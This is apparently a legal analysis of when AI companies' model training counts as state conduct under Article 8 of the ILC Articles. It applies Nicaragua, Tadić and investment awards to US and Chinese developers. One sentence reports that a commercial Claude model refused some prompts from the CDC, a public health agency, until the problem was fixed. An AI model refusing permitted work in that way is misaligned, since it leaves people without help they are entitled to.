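Most AI companies are not part of a state and hold no public powers. A government may still tell such a company what to build, or run the work so closely that the company's engineers in effect work for a ministry. Article 8, the rule on instructions, direction and control, covers these cases.

Under Article 8, a company's conduct is the state's if the company is in fact acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough, according to the International Law Commission's commentary. No law has to give the company authority, and the work does not have to be governmental, so training a model can qualify even though it is an ordinary business activity. The usual case of instructions is a government that recruits private people as auxiliaries, for example by sending "volunteers" into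 a neighbouring country. Direction and control cover a more general relationship in which officials steer the work.

The state's instructions, direction or control must relate to the specific conduct in dispute. For direction or control, the state must have directed or controlled the particular operation, and the conduct must have been an integral part of it. If a ministry directs a company's training of a translation model, that training run is the state's conduct, but the same engineers' work on a chatbot for paying customers is not.

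Article 7, which makes a state responsible for officials who disobey instructions, does not extend to companies that fall only under Article 8. According to the commentary, a state that gives a private company lawful instructions is generally not responsible if the company carries them out unlawfully. A tribunal would ask whether the unlawful conduct was "really incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it". But if the state had effective control of the operation, the conduct remains the state's even if the company ignored a particular instruction.

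Suppose a ministry orders a model of a certain size and the company trains one ten times larger. If the order is the only link between them, the larger run probably goes beyond the mission, so it is the company's own conduct and the treaty applies to it. If ministry officials controlled the training, the attribution clause would probably exempt the larger run too.

### The contras and effective control

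"Control" is the difficult word in Article 8, and the commentary takes its standard from the ICJ's 1986 judgment in Nicaragua v. United States. The Court first found that the contras were not completely dependent on the United States. It then considered the killings, kidnappings, torture and rape by the contras that Nicaragua had listed and wanted treated as acts of the United States.

Besides paying for the war, the United States gave the contras intelligence on government troop movements, radar coverage, communications equipment and supply aircraft. Edgar Chamorro, a former contra leader who gave evidence for Nicaragua, said that the CIA urged an offensive at the end of 1982 to capture and hold territory, and that when it failed the agency told the contras to go back in and keep fighting. He said the agency told them in 1983 not to destroy farms and crops, and in 1984 told them the opposite.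 The Court accepted that the contras had planned a number of operations at least in close collaboration with American advisers.

The Court held that American participation, "even if preponderant or decisive", was insufficient in itself to attribute the contras' crimes to the United States. The holding covered financing, organising, training and equipping the contras, selecting their targets and planning the whole of their operation. Even general control over a highly dependent force would not show that the United States had directed or enforced the crimes, because members of the contras could well have committed them without its control. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the crimes took place.

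The Court reached the opposite result about some Latin American operatives who mined Nicaraguan ports and attacked oil installations. As the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) later explained in its *Tadić* appeal decision (1999), American military or intelligence personnel had paid these men, given them specific instructions and supervised their work, so the attacks were acts of the United States. The contras also had American money and advice, but Nicaragua could not show that the United States had similarly directed the acts it complained about.

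The United States was still responsible for its own conduct, including arming and training the contras. The CIA had prepared a manual that advised guerrillas how to "neutralize" judges and police officials. The Court considered the manual when it assessed whether American conduct was lawful, but did not use it to attribute the contras' killings to the United States.

The judgment leaves some doubt about what the state must control. In its best-known sentence, the test is control of the operation during which a crime occurred. An earlier sentence refers to whether the United States "directed or enforced the perpetration" of the crimes, which suggests control of the crime itself, and the ICTY read the test in that stricter way. The difference could matter for AI, since a ministry might control a training run without having ordered the company to exceed the permitted size. The attribution clause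 largely avoids the problem because it refers to AI development and not to a violation, so control of the run as a whole should be enough.

### *Tadić* and overall control

The *Tadić* case was the criminal trial of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb charged over attacks on civilians in the Prijedor district of Bosnia in 1992. Some of the charges were for "grave breaches" of the Geneva Conventions, which the tribunal could punish only if the conflict was international. The Yugoslav army had formally withdrawn from Bosnia on 19 May 1992, leaving a Bosnian Serb army behind. Two states were still at war only if that army was acting for Yugoslavia. Otherwise, the war had become internal and the charges of grave breaches would fail.

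The trial judges applied the effective control test and acquitted Tadić on those counts. The prosecutors appealed, arguing that the law of state responsibility was irrelevant and that a "demonstrable link" between the Bosnian Serb army and Yugoslavia was enough. The Appeals Chamber rejected this reasoning because the law of armed conflict had no test of its own for deciding when a group acts for a state. The judges had to borrow one from the law of state responsibility, and "logically" the conditions had to be the same for both purposes. But the Chamber thought the ICJ had set the wrong test for organised groups.

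Its reasoning distinguishes a hired individual from an organised group such as an army. If a state hires someone to blow up a power station abroad, a claimant must show that the state gave specific instructions for the act or publicly approved it afterwards; general authority over that person is not enough. An organised group has a structure, a chain of command and rules, which its members normally follow, so a state that controls the group as a whole is responsible for what its members do, whether or not it ordered each act.

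Under this looser test, called overall control, the state must have a role in organising, coordinating or planning the group's military actions, in addition to financing, training and equipping it or giving it operational support. It does not have to choose the targets or plan every operation. Both courts agreed that money and weapons alone are not enough.

The Appeals Chamber found that Yugoslavia met the test, and it viewed the Yugoslav and Bosnian Serb armies as one army. They had identical structures and ranks. Yugoslavia kept paying the Bosnian Serb army's officers, and many of that army's commanders had held the same posts in the Yugoslav army. Yugoslav forces also fought alongside the Bosnian Serbs, and Yugoslavia directed and supervised the Bosnian Serb army's operations.

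The Appeals Chamber was also stricter than the Commission's commentary toward states whose agents exceed lawful instructions. In the Chamber's example, a government asks a private detective to protect a foreign diplomat, and the detective mistreats the diplomat instead. The Chamber would hold the state responsible because the state had entrusted the detective with the task. Under the commentary, a tribunal would first ask whether the mistreatment went beyond the mission.

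The ICTY's judgment is inconsistent on whether overall control applies to companies. In one passage it requires specific instructions or later approval for any group that is "not militarily organised", which would exclude an AI company. A few pages later it extends overall control to "any other hierarchically organised group", which would include almost every company with a chief executive. The reasoning about chains of command fits a company fairly well, because an engineer who receives a task from a manager usually does it. But the decisions the ICTY relied on concern irregular soldiers, revolutionary guards and the authorities in northern Cyprus, so they offer little support for a rule about businesses.

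### The Court's reply and Cassese's defence

In its 2007 judgment on the Srebrenica genocide, the International Court of Justice had to choose between the effective control and overall control tests. It found that the Bosnian Serb forces were not completely dependent on Yugoslavia, then applied effective control and found that this test was not met either. Bosnia might have had a better chance under overall control, but the Court refused to use it.

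The fullest criticism of that refusal came from Cassese (2007), in *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment*. Cassese was one of the judges in the *Tadić* appeal, so he was defending his own court's work. By his account, the ICJ gave two main reasons for rejecting overall control. The first was that the ICTY did not need to settle a general question of state responsibility in order to try an individual. The second was that overall control was "unpersuasive" as a test of responsibility, because it went beyond the three standards in Article 8 and made states responsible for too much. The ICJ accepted that the test might be suitable for deciding whether a conflict was international, but said that logic did not require the same test for responsibility, since a state's involvement in a war and its responsibility for a particular act are different matters.

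Cassese's best argument is that the Court's authority for effective control is circular. The Court announced the test in 1986 without citing any practice by states or earlier courts. The Commission adopted it in 2001, relying on that judgment. In 2007 the Court relied on its own precedent and on the Commission to declare that Article 8 reflected custom. Cassese thinks anyone who rejects *Tadić* ought to show that practice is against it. Objecting that overall control makes states responsible for too much assumes the answer, because the dispute is about how much they should be responsible for.

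Cassese's evidence from practice is respectable but open to argument. Marko Milanović objected that the main precedents cited in *Tadić* do not support it. One, a claim against Iran by an American whom revolutionary guards had forced out of the country, could be about private people exercising public functions. Another, about a Cypriot's property in northern Cyprus, could be about Turkey's jurisdiction over territory. Cassese replied that in both cases the judges attributed the acts to the state without looking for specific orders. This is true, but the Cyprus case depended on Turkey's control of occupied territory, which has no real equivalent in a training run. Cassese conceded that *Tadić* had not made the role of territorial control sufficiently clear.

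Cassese also cited a 2000 decision by the UN Working Group on Arbitrary Detention about a prison in southern Lebanon run by a local militia, the South Lebanon Army. Israel had financed the militia's weapons, trained some of its soldiers and coordinated military activity with it, but said the militia used its own judgement. The Working Group, which is not a court, applied the overall control test and concluded that the militia was acting on behalf of the Israeli army.

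He had a practical argument too. States increasingly act through militias and terrorist groups, and a victim will almost never find the order for a particular attack. An overall control test makes it harder for a state to benefit from keeping its orders secret. Vice-President Al-Khasawneh made a narrower argument in his dissent from the judgment (ICJ, 2007), preferring overall control where the state and the armed group share the aim of committing international crimes. Neither argument applies easily to an AI exemption, because a government that wants an exemption has a strong incentive to disclose its orders, and training a model is not in itself an international crime.

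Whatever custom requires, a tribunal applying a clause that refers to the ILC Articles would probably begin with effective control. The commentary requires that the state "directed or controlled the specific operation", and it treats *Tadić* as a decision about a different legal question. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) reads the commentary the same way. But the commentary also says that the necessary degree of control is a matter for appreciation in each case, and a party that wanted a looser reading would quote that sentence.

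### Is an exemption a form of classification?

The ICJ did not have to consider whether overall control is the right test for an exemption like the one in the attribution clause. It allowed that the test may be suitable for classifying a conflict, and an exemption is a form of classification. In *Tadić*, the judges had to decide which treaty rules governed a war. A tribunal applying the clause would similarly have to decide whether the treaty governed a training run, before anyone had to answer for a wrong. A government that wanted to protect a favoured company could therefore use the Court's own reasoning to argue for overall control. If the objection to that test is that it makes states responsible for too much, the objection seems to lose its force when responsibility is not at stake.

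The analogy with *Tadić* is real, but it does not help the government much. A clause that refers to the ILC Articles brings in their rules about responsibility, and the Articles have no separate rule for classification. A broad test would also have a different effect here, because it would take more AI development out of the treaty, whereas in *Tadić* it gave more people the protection of the Geneva Conventions.

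If a tribunal applied the overall control test to the exemption while general law kept the effective control test for state responsibility, a government could claim a company's training run as its own to escape the treaty, then deny responsibility for the same run if it led to a cyberattack on another country. Effective control is therefore the better reading of the clause. Drafters could remove the doubt by writing that control means effective control of the particular development work.

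### Companies that the state owns

Under the International Law Commission's commentary, the conduct of a state-owned company is not, on the face of it, the state's conduct, even though the government can usually control the company by appointing directors, replacing managers and deciding how to spend the profits. It makes no difference that the state set the company up, even by a special law. International law respects the separate identity of companies unless that identity is a mere device or a vehicle for fraud or evasion.

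The commentary illustrates the limits of this rule with two decisions of the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, which heard claims arising from the 1979 revolution. In *SEDCO v. National Iranian Oil Company*, a state-owned oil company had in effect seized property. Nobody proved that Iran had used its ownership to direct the seizure, and the tribunal did not attribute it to Iran on that basis. The tribunal did attribute a company's conduct to Iran in *Foremost Tehran v. Iran*, which the commentary cites as a case in which the state had used its ownership or control of a company "specifically in order to achieve a particular result".

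Under this rule, a wholly state-owned AI laboratory could carry out both state and private training runs. If its managers decide to train a model because they expect to sell it, the run is the laboratory's own conduct, and the attribution clause would not exempt it under Article 8. If a ministry uses its shares to make the board train a model for the air force, that run is probably the state's conduct. The size of the government's shareholding matters less than how the government used it, so even a state with a minority stake could meet the test if it forced the decision through.

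Investment tribunals have since considered how far the law on armed groups applies to their disputes. In *Bayindir v. Pakistan* (2009), a Turkish construction company complained that Pakistan's National Highway Authority, a public corporation with its own legal personality, had expelled it from a motorway project. The tribunal treated the Authority's decision to end the contract as Pakistan's own under Article 8, because the government had expressly cleared it. The tribunal recognised that other courts had required more control in cases of armed intervention and criminal responsibility, but thought their approach was not always suited to economic disputes.

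*EDF v. Romania*, also from 2009, concerned duty-free sales at Romanian airports and on the national airline, TAROM. The investor's partners were TAROM and the Bucharest airport operator, both state-owned. The tribunal found that the two companies were not state organs and were not exercising governmental authority when they ended their arrangements with the investor. It still attributed their conduct to Romania, because the transport ministry had used its control of both companies to end the contracts and replace them with auctions. This reasoning closely follows the commentary's language about a state using its control of a company to achieve a particular result.

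*Bayindir* is the better authority for a looser test, but its facts did not require one, because the government had approved the decision in dispute. In *EDF*, too, the ministry had pursued the specific result the investor complained about. Both tribunals might have found attribution under a fairly strict version of effective control. The two awards therefore support some flexibility about how a state exercises control over a company, for example through shareholder votes instead of orders in the field, but they give weaker support for dropping the requirement that control relate to the specific conduct. Both investors lost because each tribunal found that the state had not broken its obligations.

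For a state-owned laboratory, the most useful document would often be a ministry's instruction to its representatives before a board or shareholder vote. But a government that wanted an exemption could easily create such documents, for example by ordering its representatives to vote for every training run the managers had already chosen. A tribunal should therefore ask whether the vote made any difference. If the managers would have gone ahead anyway, the government has approved a commercial decision rather than used the company to achieve a result of its own.

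### One training run under both tests

Suppose a private company proposes to train a large model. A ministry pays for 60% of the computing for this one run and approves the company's safety plan. The company chooses the data, designs the model and decides when to release it.

This training run is not the state's conduct under either test. The ministry has not instructed the company to train the model. It does not have effective control, because the safety plan leaves most of the important choices to the company, and financing was insufficient in the Nicaragua case even when combined with target selection and planning. It does not have overall control either, because that requires a role in planning the group's activities in general, and the ministry has been involved in only one aspect of one project.

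The result is the same if the ministry pays for all of the computing, because dependence on public money is not control. If the ministry pays for 60% but can stop the run at any time, that power is only a potential for control until officials use it, like the American power to cut off aid to the contras. If officials stop the run and refuse to let it resume until the company removes some biological data, they have controlled one choice. It is still hard to say that they control the run, since regulators halt drug trials on safety grounds without the trials becoming the state's own research.

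The tribunal in *Bayindir* relied on the government's clearance of a decision, but the better reading is that the effect of clearance depends on what it was for. If clearance were always enough, every training run that needed a licence would be exempt. Pakistan's government was deciding whether one of its own public corporations should end a public contract, whereas a safety regulator that approves a private company's plan is deciding whether the company may pursue a project of its own.

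The ministry comes closer to overall control if its role extends to the whole company. Paying most of the company's computing bills every year would meet neither test, because that is only financing. But if its officials also sat on a committee that plans the research programme, divides the computing among projects and coordinates the work with military laboratories, the ministry would be helping to plan the company's activities as well as funding them. This would probably amount to overall control, if that test applies to companies at all.

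The state still lacks effective control over the run, because the company's own staff designed and carried it out. The treaty would therefore still cover the run if the test were effective control, but under an overall control test the attribution clause could exempt everything the company trains, including a consumer chatbot that the committee never discussed.

A state can also have effective control without overall control. If, on the original facts, the ministry's scientists instead chose the data, designed the model and supervised the training each day while the company's engineers carried out their decisions, the ministry would have effective control of that training run even if it had no influence over the rest of the company. Its lack of overall control would not prevent attribution. The ICTY itself recognised that a state which merely supports a group may direct it to commit a specific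 act, and that the direction makes the act attributable to the state.

The company could hand much of this work to AI agents without changing the attribution. Nayak and colleagues argue that, for cyber weapons, attribution under Article 8 does not depend on whether a human or a machine performed the act. The same should be true of a training run. But if the company still decides when and how to publish the model, the ministry's control of the training does not extend to the release, so the treaty might exempt the training and cover the release.

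Many arrangements fall between this example and the original one. The ministry might choose the data and leave the design to the company, or set the design and let the company's staff supervise the training. The decisions about armed groups and motorways do not establish how many of these choices the state must make. A tribunal would probably look at which choices determined what the model could do, but this is a guess, since no court has had to answer the question.

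In the last variation, the original facts stay the same except that the ministry orders the company to train this particular model at this particular size, and the company does so. The run now meets Article 8 because the company acted on the state's instructions, so there is no need to prove either kind of control, and the ministry's share of the computing costs is irrelevant.

It is less clear whether an ordinary purchase order counts as an instruction. A customer usually specifies what a supplier must deliver and lets the supplier decide how to produce it. If a ministry's contract asks for a system that translates intercepted messages, the company might adapt a model it already has. If it trains a huge new one instead, the ministry did not instruct it to do that. But if the contract requires a new model above the treaty's size limit, the ministry has ordered the training. A government could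 try to exempt a training run by adding that requirement to a contract, so drafters who want to prevent this should state that a commercial order is not by itself an instruction.

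## How do the tests sort American frontier developers?

The leading American frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are private companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The US government buys their models, examines some of them before release and has asked the companies to stop certain work. Nothing on the public record makes the training of their general-purpose models the conduct of the United States, so under the attribution clause the treaty would still cover that training. The doubtful cases are models that a company builds specially for government customers, because few terms of those contracts are public.

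None of the four companies is a state organ under Article 4. American law doesn't make any of them a government body, and they would be organs in fact only if they depended completely on a government that ran them from day to day. All of them sell to the public and to other businesses. Anthropic has also refused an important Pentagon demand, gone to court over the consequences and carried on developing models, which is hard to reconcile with complete dependence. The remaining questions concern particular dealings with the government and mostly fall under Article 8.

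### Buying a model

In 2025 the Pentagon agreed contracts of up to $200 million each with several AI companies. Anthropic's is the best documented because the relationship ended in litigation. Much of the detail comes from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, issued on 27 August 2026 in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose language model, since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a group of models dedicated to national security users. That July the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement to integrate AI across the department.

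The Pentagon's use of Claude is American state conduct under Article 4, because officials decide how to use it. By January 2026, the usage policy for Pentagon work allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. If an officer uses Claude to plan a cyberattack, the attack is an act of the United States, regardless of who trained the model.

Anthropic's own role does not meet Article 5, because the company does not intercept messages or choose targets under powers given to it by law. It supplies the model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor and, on the undisputed evidence before Judge Lin, cannot see the department's prompts or alter the model once it is running.

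The commercial versions of Claude are also straightforward under Article 8. Anthropic trains them to sell to anyone, and funding from a large government contract does not by itself make the training state conduct. Claude Gov, the set of models for national security users, is less certain. If the Pentagon ordered Anthropic to train a particular model, that training run was the state's conduct, but the public facts do not show such an order. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before the department uses it, and Anthropic only responds to their feedback and requests. A careful customer would also test a product before using it, so this testing does not show that the state directed the training.

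The line is harder to draw for Claude than for ordinary software. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic cannot patch a deployed Claude model and has to train a new model that completely replaces it. A request for different behaviour can therefore become a request for more training, even if the official making it isn't thinking about training.

One such request arose in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and other partners to fix the problem. The company can choose how to resolve a complaint like that, so the complaint probably isn't an instruction to train.

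### Directing use and directing development

Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon was over how the military could use Claude. In autumn 2025 the two began discussing a new deployment, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its usage restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance.

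Anthropic's protections for Claude illustrate the difference between use and development. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably. The commercial version also has safeguards that detect harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and customers agree to a usage policy. The Pentagon's demand concerned the usage policy, which in its case was only a contractual promise because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. If Anthropic had given way, the Pentagon could have put the same model to more uses, but the training that produced the model would still have been Anthropic's own conduct.

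If the Pentagon had instead ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude so that it no longer hesitated to select human targets, and Anthropic had done so, the retraining would have been attributable to the United States under Article 8 because it followed a specific instruction. The original training would still not have been attributable, because Anthropic had finished it for its own reasons before the order arrived.

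The distinction applies to the Pentagon's other suppliers too. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, instructed the department to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. OpenAI announced a deal to provide AI to the Pentagon around the time the department broke with Anthropic. Such a provision would give the Pentagon wide freedom to use OpenAI's models but no say over how OpenAI trains them. The same would be true of Google or xAI.

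OpenAI's deal may have gone slightly further. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer," which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later reached the press. If they did agree on technical safeguards, the Pentagon had some influence over the product. But customers often negotiate features, and agreement on one falls well short of effective control over the training run.

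Hegseth also threatened to compel Anthropic. At a meeting on 24 February, he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might force it to supply Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to meet national defence needs.

Under the Nicaragua judgment, such a threat shows only a potential for control. Had Hegseth carried it out by ordering the handover of an existing model, he would have directed the model's supply, not its development. An order to train a new model would have directed its development, so the attribution clause would have exempted the training run. A government with compulsory powers could therefore take a run outside the treaty by forcing an unwilling company to carry it out. Drafters may find this objectionable,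 but it follows from using Article 8 as the test.

### The blacklisting and the lawsuits

Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The president and the defence secretary are state organs, so their actions were the conduct of the United States under Article 4. This would be true even if American courts found the actions illegal, because under Article 7 a state answers for its organs even when they exceed their powers.

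So far the courts disagree about whether the designations were illegal. Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designation under each separately. In California, Judge Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. She struck down the designation before her and, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) noted at the time that the government was expected to appeal.

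On 25 September a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the parallel designation. The majority thought it reasonable to designate a company that would not let its products be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and rejected the retaliation claim. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

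None of these courts is deciding whether Anthropic's training is the state's conduct, and a ruling against Anthropic would not make it so. But the memo that justified the designation is relevant to that question. In it, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, warned that the Pentagon would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party". After writing this, the government would find it awkward to claim an exemption later by arguing that it had controlled the development of the same model.

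The memo described some control that Anthropic does not have. The government has since backed away from the claim that Anthropic could access models already running on national security systems, and Judge Lin found it undisputed that the company has no such access. The appeals court's majority, as quoted by Defense News, worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". Since Anthropic cannot switch off a deployed model, this worry makes most sense if the company trains the constraints into the model beforehand. On that reading, the Pentagon was objecting partly to Anthropic, rather than the Pentagon, making the development choices.

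Relations between Anthropic and the government were never wholly hostile. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about the draft contract that "we are very close here". In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model, for defensive cybersecurity work, and it later gave government partners access. It also committed substantial resources to securing critical software at no cost to its national security customers. In each case Anthropic was offering help on a model it had already built. A foreign government might cite this cooperation as evidence of state direction, but attribution would require that officials told Anthropic what to build or ran the work themselves.

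### Voluntary access under Executive Order 14409

Washington also deals with the labs in ways that don't involve purchases. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which is mostly about cybersecurity but has a section on frontier models. The text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design "a voluntary framework" for early government access. A developer could let the government examine certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, decides which models the framework covers, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities.

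This access is voluntary under the order. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also describes the review as voluntary, and warns that it will have gaps if major developers decline to take part.

The NSA's testing is state conduct under Article 4 because staff and contractors carry it out for the agency. The developer's decision to share the model is private conduct. The order gives the developer no public power under Article 5, and helping to choose trusted partners is a way of choosing customers, which any business may do. Article 8 isn't met either, because the company can decline the offer, so it is not an instruction to train anything.

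A developer can approach the government while a model is still "under development", so the review could influence the model's training. A company might learn that the framework would cover its planned model and train a less capable one to avoid the delay. That would still be a commercial response to a government policy, much as a carmaker designs a smaller engine to fall into a lower tax band.

Making the access compulsory would not change the result, because it would still be regulation. A rough way to tell regulation from direction is to ask whether the state would lose something it wanted if the company abandoned the model. A regulator has no reason to object when a developer abandons a model because the safety conditions are too expensive, but if the air force ordered the model, it loses something it wanted. No court has adopted this test, and some cases are mixed, but it explains why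 a company's training remains private conduct even under strict licensing.

Actual practice may be stricter than the order. In December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them. It said the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime, but did not name the models or the legal powers involved. Section 3(c) of the order does not rule out such powers, because it limits only what Section 3 authorises. Even so, a government that rejects a finished model has controlled its release without controlling how the company made it.

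National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, a companion document that Trump issued on 5 June, comes closer to covering development. It directs several agencies to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI, which the Congressional Research Service notes could include joint research and development. If NSA scientists and a company's engineers designed a training method together, the scientists' work would be the state's conduct under Article 4. The engineers' work would be attributable to the state only if they acted on the agency's instructions or under its effective control, and a partnership of equals might not meet either condition.

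### Orders to withhold a model

By July 2026 the administration had also required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. The requirement was an act of the United States under Article 4. Anthropic exercised no governmental authority by complying, since any business can stop serving its customers.

The suspension was probably also attributable to the United States under Article 8, because Anthropic was acting on a government order directed at one company and about one model. Those who obey a general rule, such as drivers who stop at a red light, act on their own account even though the state requires what they do.

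This would seldom matter in an ordinary dispute, because a foreign customer's government could complain about the order itself, which is state conduct on any view. It would not have to show that Anthropic's compliance was too.

Anthropic had built the model before the government stepped in, and attribution depends on the state's role when the conduct took place. An order to stop offering the model therefore does not make its training the state's conduct. The same would be true of an order under export-control law, which restricts who may receive a sensitive technology. By issuing such an order, the government treats the model as a private product that could be dangerous in the wrong hands, which is, if anything, evidence against state development.

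In a staged release, a developer gives a model to selected users before the general public, and the choice of those users has to be assessed separately from the model's training. Anthropic briefed senior officials about Mythos before releasing it outside the company, but Judge Lin's account does not suggest that they dictated the release. If officials had instructed Anthropic to give the model to particular hospitals and banks first, that choice might have been attributable to the state, but the training would still have been Anthropic's own conduct. A staged release of an OpenAI model such as GPT-5.6 would raise the same question about who chose the early users.

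These examples show a gap in the attribution clause, which exempts "AI development" without defining it. If development includes release, a government could exempt the release of a privately trained model by directing who received it. A treaty that restricts both training and release should therefore apply the exemption to each separately.

### The NSA's request to pause cryptography research

In the second half of 2026, several labs found that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google shared this finding with the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that evaluates AI models. The labs had not broken encryption but thought it plausible that they could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because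 intelligence officials feared that China might steal it.

VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all of the labs complied with the NSA's request to pause. But a Reuters story, published by The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, cites two people familiar with the matter who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all had. They said Google's research had come to a near standstill in November, and one of them said Anthropic had paused in October.

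In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced no pause. The two companies said that they had restricted access to their findings, consulted the government about disclosure and begun adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. The statement doesn't contradict the Reuters account, since a company can pause without announcing it, but that account relies on anonymous sources.

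The request was the conduct of the United States under Article 4. It gave the companies no public power, so Article 5 does not apply. Under Article 8, much depends on whether a request can be an instruction. In the commentary's example, a state sends "volunteers" abroad, who by definition could have declined. This suggests that an instruction need not be legally binding, as long as the company acted because the state asked. Any lab that paused for that reason was arguably acting on the state's instructions, and its pause would be attributable to the United States.

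A company could answer that it might have stopped anyway, because publishing a method for breaking widely used encryption would harm its customers and its reputation. But in a podcast quoted in the Reuters story, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described decisions about how such work proceeds and "who sees what when" as ones that the government had correctly decided to make. His remark is fair evidence that OpenAI defers to the government on this subject, though he did not say that it had received an order.

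The earlier research was the companies' own conduct, whether or not the pause is attributable to the state. By Anthropic's account, researchers at the two firms separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, then reported them to the government. The NSA could not have been directing work that it learned about from those reports, and a later request to stop does not make that work the state's conduct.

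The pause would also not help a government that wanted an exemption. A treaty that limits AI development does not prohibit a company from stopping, so the attribution clause would have nothing to exempt. The government's role would matter if the work resumed on different terms. According to The Jerusalem Post, the NSA is considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive cryptography research and to insist on seeing significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements.

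Neither proposal would amount to direction. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting, and the company later defied the Pentagon. A duty to report findings would still let the company choose its research. But if the NSA let the research resume only with a model it had told the company to train, and supervised the work each day, the clause would exempt that training.

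A classified contract may already include an arrangement of this kind. The table gives the results based on public facts and lists the secret terms that would change them.

| Episode | Article 4: state organ | Article 5: governmental authority | Article 8: instructions, direction or control | What a secret contract could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon purchases of Claude, from 2025 | Pentagon's use is state conduct; Anthropic's training is not | Not met | Not met for commercial Claude; uncertain for Claude Gov | An order to train a specified model would make that run state conduct |
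| Demand for all lawful uses, and blacklisting, 2026 | Demand and blacklisting are state conduct | Not met | Not met, because the dispute concerned use | An order to retrain a model would make the retraining state conduct |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Government testing is state conduct | Not met | Not met, because access is voluntary | Government control of a joint project could make the company's share state conduct |
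| Order to suspend access to an Anthropic model, by July 2026 | Order is state conduct | Not met | Probably met for the suspension; not met for the training | Proof that the government had ordered the model in the first place would make its training state conduct |
| NSA request to pause cryptography research, 2026 | Request is state conduct | Not met | Arguably met for any pause it caused; not met for earlier research | NSA orders for the earlier research, or NSA control of resumed work, would make that work state conduct |

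## How do the tests sort Chinese developers and state-owned developers elsewhere?

On the public facts, when private Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai train models, that is their own conduct and not the state's, as it is for their American rivals. The treaty would therefore still cover it under the attribution clause. State ownership changes the result less than a newcomer would expect. The clause would mainly exempt public institutes that turn out to be state organs, and any company, state-owned or private, that trains a particular model because officials told it to.

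### Is any Chinese company really private?

Some Western critics argue that China has no real boundary between public and private business, because a company cannot refuse what Communist Party or state officials ask of it. *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, even claims that the party announced in 2017 that it would compel citizens and companies to steal secrets from other countries. On the critics' view, DeepSeek is not really independent, and its work is the state's.

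The complete-dependence test requires proof that the state actually runs the company. The critics are in effect claiming that every Chinese company meets this test, but most of their evidence concerns what officials could do if they wanted to. Golden shares (small state stakes with special rights) and party committees inside companies might help to prove control, but only if someone can show how officials used them. The critics' argument is also too broad, since it applies to a restaurant as well as to DeepSeek. Under the attribution clause, it would exempt China's entire AI industry, which these critics presumably don't want.

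Chinese companies are harder to judge from outside. Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand in public and then sued, which is good evidence of its independence. A Chinese company that received a similar demand would probably negotiate or comply quietly, and outsiders would learn little about whether it could have refused. This lack of evidence is a reason to be less confident about the Chinese companies, but it doesn't show that the state controls them.

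### The National Intelligence Law

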